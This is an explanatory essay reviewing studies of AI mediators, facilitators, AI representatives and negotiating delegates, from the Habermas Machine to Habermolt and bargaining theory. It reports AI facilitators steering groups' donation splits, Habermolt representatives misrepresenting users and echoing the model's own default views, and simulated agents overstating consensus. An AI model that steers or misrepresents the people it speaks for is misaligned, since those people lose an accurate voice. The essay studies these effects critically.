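Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, their AI mediator, on 5,734 people in the UK. Participants narrowly preferred its statements to those of human mediators (56%, where 50% would be a tie). They also rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. According to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the machine was better at presenting the majority's position but not significantly better at including the minority's.

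The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The researchers picked one person at random from each group of six to write the group's statement. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* adds that this statement did not go through the criticism and revision that the machine's did. The humans needed several minutes to write a statement, while the machine needed a few seconds. So the machine writes slightly better statements than an ordinary member of the group, but the comparison provides little evidence of how it would do against a trained mediator.

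People can like a statement and still disagree about the question, so the researchers also asked participants for their positions on the question before and after. Groups that used the machine ended up less divided, with people moving towards the majority's view. People who only shared their opinions with one another showed no significant shift.

*habermas machine* reports that human mediators raised agreement by about as much as the machine did, so the rise in agreement is not strong evidence for the machine. Views converged even in groups that preferred the human's statement. The procedure of writing, reading and responding may therefore matter more than who runs it. If so, the machine's advantage is that it can run the procedure quickly for many groups, which Tessler and colleagues also see as its main promise.

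In one session on compulsory voting, the winning statement suggested that the government should invest in encouraging people to vote, which none of the five participants had proposed. By the end, four of them had converged on opposing fines for people who don't vote, while the fifth still disagreed.

The shifts in opinion were small. Tessler said at a talk described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. The experiments may also have missed some of the angriest arguments. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* notes that a language model generated the questions and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments.

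A shift towards the majority could mean that the machine is drowning out dissent. To check this, the researchers turned the opinions and statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how far each statement leaned towards either side. In the first round, minority views carried about as much weight as their share of the group. After the critiques they carried more, probably because the minority found more to object to in the first statement and its critiques pulled the revision its way. The researchers also found no statistical link between a statement's bias and the way people changed their minds.

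The researchers repeated the experiment as a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, recruited with the help of the Sortition Foundation to reflect the UK population. The main results held up, so they probably don't depend on the kind of person who volunteers for online studies. But no policy depended on the statements, and participants had little reason to fight over the wording. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the researchers never measured whether people came to trust or respect one another more. People could endorse a well-phrased compromise and remain just as hostile to one another.

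### Dividing a donation budget

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators that join a group's conversation and guide it rather than write its conclusion. Groups of three chatted online for five minutes about how to divide a budget among three charities, and then each member privately chose a final split. The researchers donated $7,200 based on these choices, giving more weight to groups whose members chose more similar splits.

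The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three different language models. The second, with 675 people, compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. One style mainly summarised the discussion, and the other looked for problems such as a group agreeing before anyone had given reasons. Each group tried all three arrangements in random order, so the study could have detected quite a small effect. The estimated effects on agreement were positive, but none was statistically significant.

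Participants still preferred to have a facilitator, although many of those who didn't said their group had agreed easily without one. People who liked the facilitators often credited them with making sure everyone was heard, but the transcripts and ratings don't support this. In the transcripts, members' contributions were about as unequal with a facilitator as without. In the ratings people gave straight after each discussion, "felt heard" averaged 4.4 out of 5 with a facilitator and 4.5 without.

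The AI facilitators also wrote a lot. In the first study, the facilitator built on GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, nearly six times as many as the three participants combined.

The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. An even split would have given each charity 33%. The transcripts suggest that facilitators steered groups by repeating participants' proposals, which could turn one person's unusual suggestion into everyone's starting point.

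Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, so it needs to be repeated. Still, nine charities and two facilitators gave only 18 comparisons, and chance would rarely produce a difference as strong as the one for the Global Fund for Women among so few. A human summarising the discussion might have had the same effect, but the studies had no human facilitators for comparison.

### Why did one study find more agreement than the other?

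Tessler's team compared mediation with only sharing opinions, whereas Parisi and colleagues compared a facilitated conversation with an ordinary one, which is much harder to improve on. In the first round of the charity studies, the typical group scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after five minutes of talk, so a facilitator could add little. Everyone had the same information about the charities, and groups had a reason to agree because agreeing gave them more say over the money.

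The systems differed too. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the charity studies used off-the-shelf models with fairly simple instructions.

If a lack of room for improvement explains the charity result, facilitators should do better where ordinary conversation often goes wrong. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such situation with 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw only part of the evidence, and each part favoured a different candidate. Groups in this position often fail because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

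The AI facilitator was not told which candidate was best. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be settling on one too soon. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without AI (33%) and in 26 of 46 with it (57%). The success rate was the same whether the AI addressed the whole group or sent each member private messages.

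Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so here AI did increase consensus. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so some of the gain may have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already favored that candidate.

Members shared only modestly more information with the facilitator's help. Between them, they held six private facts about the best candidate, and they revealed an average of 1.7 without AI and 2.3 when the facilitator addressed the whole group. As in the charity studies, the facilitator didn't make the amount each person wrote more equal, even though it prompted quiet members.

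| | Habermas Machine | Charity budget | Choice of candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people take part | Write opinions and critiques separately | Chat for five minutes | Chat for at least five minutes |
| What the AI does | Writes the group's statement | Guides the chat | Guides the chat, openly or in private messages |
| Compared with | A statement by a group member, or sharing opinions without a mediator | Chat without AI | Chat without AI |
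| Measure of success | Preference for the statement, and change in people's positions | Similarity of the members' budgets | All three choose the best candidate |
| Main obstacle | Different opinions | Little, since most groups nearly agreed after talking | Different information |

The result for job candidates needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Córdova and colleagues had to exclude 48 groups, mostly because somebody never cast a final vote. They also cite an experiment by Alsobay and others (2026) in which AI facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. It found no significant difference between AI facilitators and participants asked to facilitate. Similarly, the Habermas Machine reduced division about as well as amateur mediators did.

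The task also had a correct answer, unlike a dispute over parking or the voting age. A facilitator that helps people combine facts may not help much when they know the same facts but want different things.

### Can AI help a lone dissenter?

Someone may also stay quiet because disagreeing is risky. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, recreated this problem with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers gave the junior instructions that favoured a different choice from the seniors', and said the junior's pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

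Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. The AI regularly posted arguments against the majority's view. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Psychological safety here means how safe they felt to disagree.

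| | No AI | AI argues against the majority | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The juniors liked having an AI that raised its own objections to the majority view, because they no longer stood out as the only critic. The private channel, meant to protect them further, made them feel worse. Several had expected the group to take their views more seriously if the AI expressed them, but the seniors dismissed what it said. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn, which came only once every eight messages.

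Juniors with the private channel typed about 23% more than those without AI but did not send more messages. The difference in typing was not significant after Lee and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and the AI seems to have done little to change that. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the ratings are rough estimates.

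The Habermas Machine gave dissenters extra weight after their critiques, while the system in Lee's experiment left them feeling ignored. One reason may be that the Habermas Machine writes the text that the group votes on, so a critique can change the proposal. Lee's system could only add messages to a chat, and the three more powerful people in the group could ignore them.

### Public consultations

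People outside a laboratory first have to decide whether to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. These people had not seen what the AI could produce, whereas the charity participants had worked with an AI facilitator, and most thought better of it afterwards. But a public consultation leaves out the views of people who are put off at the start.

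Polis has the longest record in public use. vTaiwan, a project of volunteers and officials, used it in 2015 to consult the Taiwanese public about Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted proper insurance for passengers and better taxi services. The organisers took points like these to a public meeting with officials, taxi companies and Uber. In 2016 the government adopted rules that allowed taxis to work through apps.

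The consultation probably influenced those rules, but the effect of Polis is hard to separate from that of the meeting and the ordinary lobbying around it. The government was also free to ignore the results. Critics, including a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, saw this as the project's main weakness.

In early 2025, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to say what they wanted for the next 25 years. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarise their answers. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them.

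That is impressive participation for a small city, although the participants were self-selected. The agreement is less impressive, because residents could vote for better roads, more parks and lower taxes without saying which mattered most. The charity studies made people divide a fixed budget. Local leaders intended to use the results in a long-term plan, so it may take years to see whether the consultation affects what the county builds.

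### Dialogues during conflicts

The United Nations has used a similar approach in peacebuilding since 2020. It runs online dialogues on Remesh, a platform where people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Software estimates how each person would have voted on the answers they didn't see. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) count more than 60 of these dialogues, in places including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. One supported ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Diplomats evidently find the dialogues worth holding, but the count doesn't show how often they have changed what negotiators agreed to.

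Konya and colleagues added language models to this process in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. About 100 people took part in separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 then joined a dialogue among all three groups.

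The separate dialogues were meant to build enough trust for a joint one. Each side listed what it would not accept from the other and what it would not do itself, and the lists turned out to be compatible. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had independently ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians.

In the joint dialogue, software picked out the answers with the most support across the groups, and a language model turned them into clear statements. Native speakers and representatives of each side checked the wording before everyone voted. Konya and colleagues scored each statement by its support in the group that favoured it least, which kept the largest group from deciding the result. A statement with 95% support in two groups and 60% in the third would score 60%.

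The process produced ten joint statements, each with at least 84% support in every group. Five were demands to world leaders, and these had at least 90% support. All three groups ranked the same demand first, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

At the start of the project, many people doubted that the sides could find meaningful common ground. But all the participants were already working for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general would agree on. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study and had no comparison group. They also published only selected results because the subject is sensitive.

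People did so much of the work that it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. For example, one of the most useful advances came from a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers who met to discuss the first results. Israeli participants had said they would not accept any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, and some of the organisers feared that this would rule out discussing its causes. The group agreed to distinguish between justifying the attack, which meant calling it morally right, and explaining why it happened, and later dialogues did the same.

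The project turned the five demands into a joint letter for the Alliance to use in its briefings and advocacy. The letter gave the peacebuilders a common position to take to governments, but a ceasefire depended on leaders and armed groups who had not taken part in the dialogue.

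## What is lost when AI mediates or deliberates for people?

People can endorse a group statement without having deliberated in the political theorists' sense, which means giving reasons, answering each other's objections and sometimes changing their minds. Nobody in the Habermas Machine experiments did this with another person. In the village, Ben might learn from one of the machine's drafts that some residents can't walk far, but he couldn't ask Cleo whether her mother would manage the walk from the yard behind his shop.

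### The case against the Habermas Machine

Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine is designed as if deliberation must produce agreement. Its procedure always ends with a winning statement, so a group can't conclude that its members want incompatible things. He also thinks DeepMind's researchers misread Habermas, who in 2022 called consensus "unattainable". In his reading, Habermas asks people to be open to persuasion instead of simply trying to impose their views. They may still disagree at the end, and any decision they reach stays open to challenge.

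Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to want. This doesn't quite describe the experiments, because participants' positions did shift. He replies that the shift can't have come from argument between participants, so the machine must have imposed it. "Imposed" seems too strong, because the drafts included other people's reasons, and in a survey afterwards participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But people don't always notice what changed their minds, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from other people's reasons and how much from the drafts being well written.

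His objection that participants never argue with one another is harder to dispute. Sætra's article in Communications of the ACM makes the same point by describing people who sit in separate pods and talk only to the machine. He thinks friction between people is among the most important parts of democracy, because an angry or hurt response can show what somebody values. He also worries that people who see a machine as neutral will examine its statements less closely. Reber, in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, says such tools resemble sophisticated surveys more than deliberation.

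These critics seem to be in the minority. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, say the dominant view among specialists in deliberative democracy is hopeful about AI. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, share that hope but are wary of software that writes the agreement itself. They prefer software such as Polis, which finds agreement among things people have already said. They also cite an experiment by Argyle and others (2023), in which a language model suggested rewordings to people in political conversations. Participants understood each other better, and their views on policy didn't shift.

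That experiment suggests that AI can help people talk without speaking for them. But a strict preference for discovered agreement would count against the weekend ban because no villager had proposed it, even though suggesting such options is part of a human mediator's job.

### The designers' reply

Tessler and colleagues defended the approach in their 2026 paper, which they first presented in April 2025, six months before Palomo Hernández's article appeared. They cite Sætra, and were therefore answering this kind of criticism rather than Palomo Hernández's article in particular.

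The political scientist James Fishkin described a trilemma for democracies. They want many people to take part, everyone's voice to count equally, and people to think carefully, but it is hard to get all three at once. An election includes everyone equally but asks for little thought. An online forum lets anyone argue, but organised groups can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives a fair sample of people time to think, but it usually has only 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues.

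Tessler and colleagues think the machine could ease this trade-off through its speed, fairness and scale. They cite the US rules for allocating donated kidneys as an example of how slow good consultation can be. Patients, doctors and others revised the rules through public consultation, and the result was widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

Tessler and colleagues answer the complaint about agreement fairly well. An AI mediator could equally write that a group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. They also describe its statements as proposals that people can reject, not as binding policy. If organisers respect that, the decision stays open to challenge, as Habermas wanted. But they warn that aiming for endorsement in large groups could produce bland, uninformative text.

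They largely concede that participants lose something by never meeting. Private participation lets people say what they think without worrying how it looks, but it does little to build trust or empathy. They say it is an open question whether a good proposal needs trust and empathy, and the answer probably depends on the purpose. Colleagues settling the wording of a document may manage without them, while people trying to end a conflict may not.

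The reply is weaker on how people form their preferences. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original design did not address the quality of participants' contributions. They suggest that an AI system could inform people about the issue beforehand and help them express their views. That might well produce better opinions, but it would add another private conversation with a machine, and people still wouldn't test their reasons on each other.

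The claim about scale is still a forecast, because the experiments used small groups. For a thousand residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would produce a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to catch. However, a view held by one resident in ten might have a single supporter at each table and could disappear in the first round.

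How much these losses matter depends on what the machine replaces. A village of a hundred households can meet in a hall, so it would give up a real conversation by using the machine instead. In a country of millions, where people can't all meet, the alternative may be an ordinary opinion poll, and then calling the machine a sophisticated survey is a weak criticism.

### Sending an AI representative

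Joseph Low and Oscar Duys went beyond mediation by building Habermolt, a public website where AI representatives deliberate for absent people.

*Habermolt*, their May 2026 paper with three colleagues, explains how it works. Suppose Cleo signs up. Her representative interviews her and records what it learns in its memory, a text document it uses for every topic. On a schedule she chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows her views well enough. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences on her behalf. Cleo can also send it to a particular discussion, but it interviews her about that topic first.

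Each representative can read all the opinions and propose a group statement, and each ranks the proposals, but the representatives don't argue with one another. The Schulze method then picks a winner, as in the Habermas Machine, and the site recalculates the result whenever somebody adds a statement or changes a ranking. Low and Duys acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that this rule guarantees a consensus. A "consensus" on the site is therefore not evidence that anybody agrees.

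Cleo can edit her representative's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time. Once a week, the site emails her the contribution that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

By May 2026 the site had 159 representatives, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Of the 91 people whose representatives had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. It seems more likely that most of the others weren't checking their representatives' opinions than that they were satisfied with them. Low and Duys observe that nobody bothers to check a representative when the outcome won't change anything.

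In the few corrections, some users softened claims, for example by describing AI as "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure, and others added considerations that the representative had left out. The site instructs representatives to state a clear position without hedging or presenting both sides, which may partly explain these problems. Those instructions would serve Cleo badly, because she likes the idea of a ban but worries about her mother. Correcting the memory changes only what her representative writes in future, so she would have to find and fix its earlier opinions herself.

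Representatives that worked from memory also tended to sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began "Technical safety governance is". On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.75 when representatives worked from memory and 0.65 when they had interviewed their users about the topic. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive. These results suggest the language model was filling gaps with its own usual answer. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more definite views. The test also measured only how much the opinions varied, not whether they matched what the users would have said.

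The paper compares ten ways of producing a group statement and reports a trade-off. The site's own method scored best at representing participants, but its statements were vague. Asking a language model to write one specific statement produced text that a policymaker could use more easily but that reportedly represented people less well. The evidence that it represented them less well is weak, because the two AI judges that scored the statements using participants' profiles disagreed. One preferred the specific statement to a standard one in 87% of its clear verdicts, and the other in only 26%.

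Low and Duys accept that two problems would remain even if an AI represented people accurately. People sharpen their views and build civic habits by arguing, and these could decay if software argues for them. Predicting what someone wants is also different from having that person's authority to act. They reply that Habermolt is for decisions that would otherwise exclude people altogether, such as a tenants' committee approving a rent increase while most tenants are at work.

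The defence is reasonable as long as the committee treats the opinions as extra information. It fails if the committee counts 200 representatives as 200 tenants who took part, because most of the tenants never saw what was sent in their names.

A memory that lets software speak for someone on any subject is also a detailed record of that person's politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists surveillance and manipulation among the concerns about such systems. Its design reconstructs viewpoints from the public behaviour of political representatives, so it needs no data from citizens. This protects citizens' privacy but gives them no part in shaping what the system says.

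### Would the people have agreed too?

*Habermolt* credits Jarrett and others (2025) with the demanding standard that AI representatives should lead a group to the outcome its members would have reached themselves. Shao (2026) came close to testing this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, which replayed 100 online discussions with AI agents in place of the people.

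The groups had worked on the Wason task, a well-known logic puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "every vowel has an even number on the back". For that rule, the right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people get it wrong. Shao gave each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion, told it to defend that answer, and let the agents talk. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, either in an ordinary chat mode or in one that reasons at length before answering.

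The agents agreed far more often than the people had. In the original record, 24% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 86% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Part of that gap is an artefact, because about a fifth of the people never posted anything and the record kept whatever answer they had last selected. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, 51% of the human groups agreed, compared with 85% and 96% of the agent groups. Shao chose this fairer comparison after seeing the results, but a comparison based on the answers people actually submitted gives almost the same gaps.

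To test whether the agents were just remembering a famous puzzle, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle. The table shows the share of groups in which all the agents agreed.

| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54% | 32% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84% | 12% |
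| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

In reasoning mode, the groups agreed almost every time on both versions, but they were mostly right on the original puzzle and mostly wrong on the reworded one. Their agreement was therefore very weak evidence that they had found the answer. No people tried the reworded puzzle, and its rule is less natural, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better on it.

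The human groups agreed far less often, but the share of people with the right answer still rose from 11% before the discussion to 33% afterwards. This fits Palomo Hernández's view that deliberation can succeed without ending in agreement.

Much of the agreement in reasoning mode didn't depend on discussion. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle, 91% of those groups were still unanimous. Only 17% of the agents in this mode kept the answer they had to defend. Discussion mattered much more in chat mode, where 31% of groups agreed when the messages were hidden and 87% agreed when agents could read them. But the extra agreement included many more wrong answers.

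The main reason not to treat simulated agreement as human agreement is that agents built on one model share its habits and mistakes. If five people reach the same conclusion separately, each adds some evidence that it is right, or at least that people tend to find it convincing. With five agents built on the same model, the fifth may add almost no evidence beyond the first.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found a similar problem with political opinions. They simulated a 2017 event in South Korea in which a citizen panel considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real survey respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 59% both before and after the final three-day session. With all six language models they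 tried, the simulated discussions ended with a majority against, and support ranged from 31% to 49%.

The agents' opinions also moved about as much when they couldn't hear each other. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave agents an argument against their current position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own earlier statement, but far fewer did when it was labeled as another participant's. A transcript of such a discussion can therefore look like people persuading each other when there is very little persuasion.

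Simulated groups may sometimes understate agreement rather than overstate it. Shao also used agents to replay a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents stayed further apart than the students had. The study had only 20 students in five groups, so this result is only suggestive. But if the error can go in either direction, subtracting a fixed amount from simulated agreement won't correct it.

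These studies don't affect the main results for the Habermas Machine, because people voted on its statements and reported their own positions. They also apply less directly to Habermolt, because its representatives can draw on an interview and users can correct them, whereas Shao gave each agent a single answer and Jang's team gave each agent five facts about a person. Habermolt has this advantage only if users make the corrections, and so far few have.

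Simulated discussions may also help people find arguments. Jang and colleagues' agents gave varied reasons on both sides, although the researchers could not check whether real citizens would have raised the same ones. That doesn't matter for some purposes. If an agent points out that ambulances need to get down the main street, the village should consider that even if no villager would have thought of it.

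## How would AI delegates bargain, and what can they not overcome?

In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each side has its own AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediates between them. For example, the village would have one delegate, and the miller, whose land the dike has to cross, would have another.

The miller's delegate would start by reading whatever he gave it, such as the deed to the land and the mill's accounts. It would ask him about important points the papers left unclear. He might say he wants at least 2,000 coins, but would take 1,500 if the village also mended his weir. The delegate would then choose a strategy and start trading offers. The village might propose something he had never mentioned, such as renting the strip. The delegate would check with him only if the matter was important and it wasn't confident of his answer. Finally, it would bring him a proposal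 and explain the trade-offs and why it would be hard to get more.

The two delegates could bargain directly, but Forethought adds the mediator so that each side can share information in confidence. If the miller tells the mediator he would settle for 1,500 coins and a new weir, the mediator can look for terms that suit both sides without telling the village his limit. A trusted third party would run the mediator. When the stakes are high, Forethought would like cryptography and open code to replace some of that trust, but it concedes that good enough security doesn't exist yet. It suggests starting with low-stakes questions, such as the temperature of an office.

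Some preferences are much easier to pass on to a delegate than others. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout, and small errors about each can add up to a bad choice. In a comment on their paper, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild adds that people often don't know exactly what they want, so a delegate may be most useful in helping them find out.

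Consumer agents already do some of a delegate's work. In 2025 Shahidi and colleagues wrote that agents could shop, search and negotiate for people, though imperfectly. Rothschild describes two common kinds. A customer's agent uses websites by reading pages, filling in forms and clicking, while a business's agent answers questions on the company's own site. The customer's agent resembles a delegate, but it deals with web pages, which can't make counter-offers. The business's agent can reply to customers but serves the business, and neither arrangement includes a neutral mediator.

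Online platforms also have reasons to keep outside agents away, since an agent that compares every shop is hard to steer towards the platform's preferred products. Shahidi and colleagues liken a platform's own agent to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. The agent is convenient and works well on the platform, but customers can't use it elsewhere, and it may favour the platform. Rothschild expects that customers' agents will eventually deal directly with businesses' agents, unless platforms block communication between them.

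### Would cheaper bargaining lead to more deals?

The economic case for delegates goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that using a market has costs. People have to find each other, learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance. Economists call these transaction costs. A deal that would make two people 40 coins better off isn't worth pursuing if it takes 60 coins' worth of their time, but it is worth pursuing if delegates can do the work for one coin. A "Coasean singularity" would be a world in which these costs had almost disappeared.

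Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take on many tasks that people wouldn't otherwise attempt. Computing time is cheap, so a delegate could run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, and might start bargaining over a summer rental in January of the year before. They expect agents to catch on first where the stakes are high and people already hire human agents, as with houses and jobs. Rothschild thinks later gains may come from vast numbers of tiny deals, some worth less than a cent. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of authors who license individual works to AI developers, using agents to find buyers, settle prices and control access.

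Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, takes the idea much further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a delivery truck whose delegate learns that the residents of a street will charge it for diesel fumes, and then either pays them or reroutes it. A property developer would pay the neighbours instead of lobbying the planning authority. Krier thinks bargaining could replace a good deal of regulation, but he would keep the state to enforce contracts and to forbid what nobody should be able to buy, such as a bioweapon.

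One homeowner can block a deal like the developer's by holding out for an absurd price, just as one villager could block the road that needed every villager's signature. Krier suggests that homeowners privately enter the least they would accept, and that software combine their figures into one offer with the same price for everyone. He argues that exaggerating wouldn't raise anyone's payment and might kill the deal. This is doubtful, because if everyone has to consent and gets the same payment, the most reluctant homeowner's figure sets that payment, so this person can gain by exaggerating. Krier would also tax people on the price they claim, which discourages exaggeration but penalises anyone who really is that attached to their home.

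Making bargaining easier can also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues warn that if agents can send out job applications with almost no effort, employers will get more than they can sensibly judge, and an application will no longer show that the applicant cares about the job. Platforms may have to reintroduce some friction, for example by charging a fee to post.

Bryan (2025) is sceptical for a different reason in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on a related paper about AI agents. He grants for the sake of argument that agents will understand their instructions and try to follow them, but he still expects institutions to hold them back, perhaps for many years. Suppose a carmaker's delegate is buying a part. It has to find out what the part is worth to the factory, but workers whose careers depend on the answer may hide it. If the delegate then negotiates a 20,000-page contract,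 somebody has to sign it and perhaps be liable for terms that no person could read. The seller also needs to know that the delegate really speaks for the carmaker. Bryan compares this with farming, where electricity and engines brought their largest benefits only after decades of work on tractors, pumps, grain stores and power grids.

These objections are strongest for large organisations and complicated contracts. Two neighbours who want to share the cost of a fence don't need a 20,000-page contract, so small deals between individuals may come sooner. Obadia (2026), in the plan for a British research programme on such agents, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. But deals that are easy to make are worth little if nobody keeps them, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an agent's promises are weak when someone can start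 it and shut it down at will.

### Why would worthwhile deals still fail?

Even if all these problems were solved, so that delegates bargained for free and followed their instructions perfectly, the miller and the village would still have reason to misstate their limits. This is the problem behind the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

Suppose the miller's limit and the village's limit are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12,000 coins, and each side knows only its own. The land should change hands whenever the village values it more than the miller does.

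The mediator could ask both sides for their limits and, if the village's is higher, set the price halfway between them. If both were honest, every worthwhile sale would go through. But suppose the miller's true limit is 2,000 coins and he expects the village to be honest. He gains about 2,083 coins on average if he tells the truth and about 2,778 if he claims his limit is 5,333, because the better price on the remaining sales more than makes up for the sales he loses. The village has the same incentive to understate its limit.

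Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium for this game in which each side allows for the other's exaggeration. The miller asks for two-thirds of his limit plus 3,000 coins, and the village offers two-thirds of its limit plus 1,000. With limits of 2,000 and 6,000, he asks for 4,333, the village offers 5,000, and they trade at about 4,667. If the village's limit were 4,500, it would offer only 4,000 and there would be no sale, even though trading would gain the two sides 2,500 coins in total. They trade only when their limits are at least 3,000 coins apart, a quarter of the whole range.

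Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without outside money, no voluntary way of bargaining does better on average in this case. Two people who each write a price on a slip of paper can therefore do as well as any pair of AI delegates, provided they play the equilibrium strategies.

The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the sales that fail are the ones with least to gain. Take the range of limits as 0 to 1, and let d be the amount by which the village's limit exceeds the miller's. A gap of d has probability density 1 − d. If the land changes hands whenever the gap is at least g, the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from g to 1, or

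1/6 − g²/2 + g³/3

The expected gain from trade is 1/6 if every worthwhile sale goes through (g = 0) and 9/64 if the gap must be at least 1/4. The best scheme therefore captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains.

| How the sale works | Worthwhile sales completed | Possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides are honest | 100% | 100% |
| Best voluntary scheme without outside money | 56% | 84% |
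| A coin toss decides who makes one final offer | 50% | 75% |
| A broker maximises its own profit | 25% | 50% |

The last row shows a broker who controls all trade between the two sides. The broker makes the most profit by completing only sales with a gap of at least 6,000 coins, which eliminates half the possible gains. The broker then keeps half of what is left. A mediation business that earns its money this way isn't neutral, even if it treats the buyer and the seller alike.

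### Why can't a cleverer scheme avoid the loss?

To make honesty each side's best choice, the mediator has to stop either side from getting a better price by lying. It could pay the miller whatever limit the village reports, and charge the village whatever limit the miller reports. Each side's report would then affect only whether the sale happened, and each would want it to happen exactly when it was worthwhile.

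But with limits of 2,000 and 6,000, the miller receives 6,000 coins and the village pays 2,000, so someone else must supply the other 4,000. The shortfall always equals the gain from the sale and averages 2,000 coins per negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula for the smallest possible subsidy gives the same amount, so no other voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile sale with a smaller subsidy.

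The theorem covers haggling as well as formal schemes like this one. For any way of bargaining, and any strategies that form an equilibrium, a coordinator could privately ask both sides for their limits and then carry out their strategies for them. Neither side would gain by lying to the coordinator, because it could have made the same gain by changing its strategy in the original negotiation, and equilibrium rules that out. Two faithful AI delegates would do the same job as this coordinator, so the theorem applies to them too.

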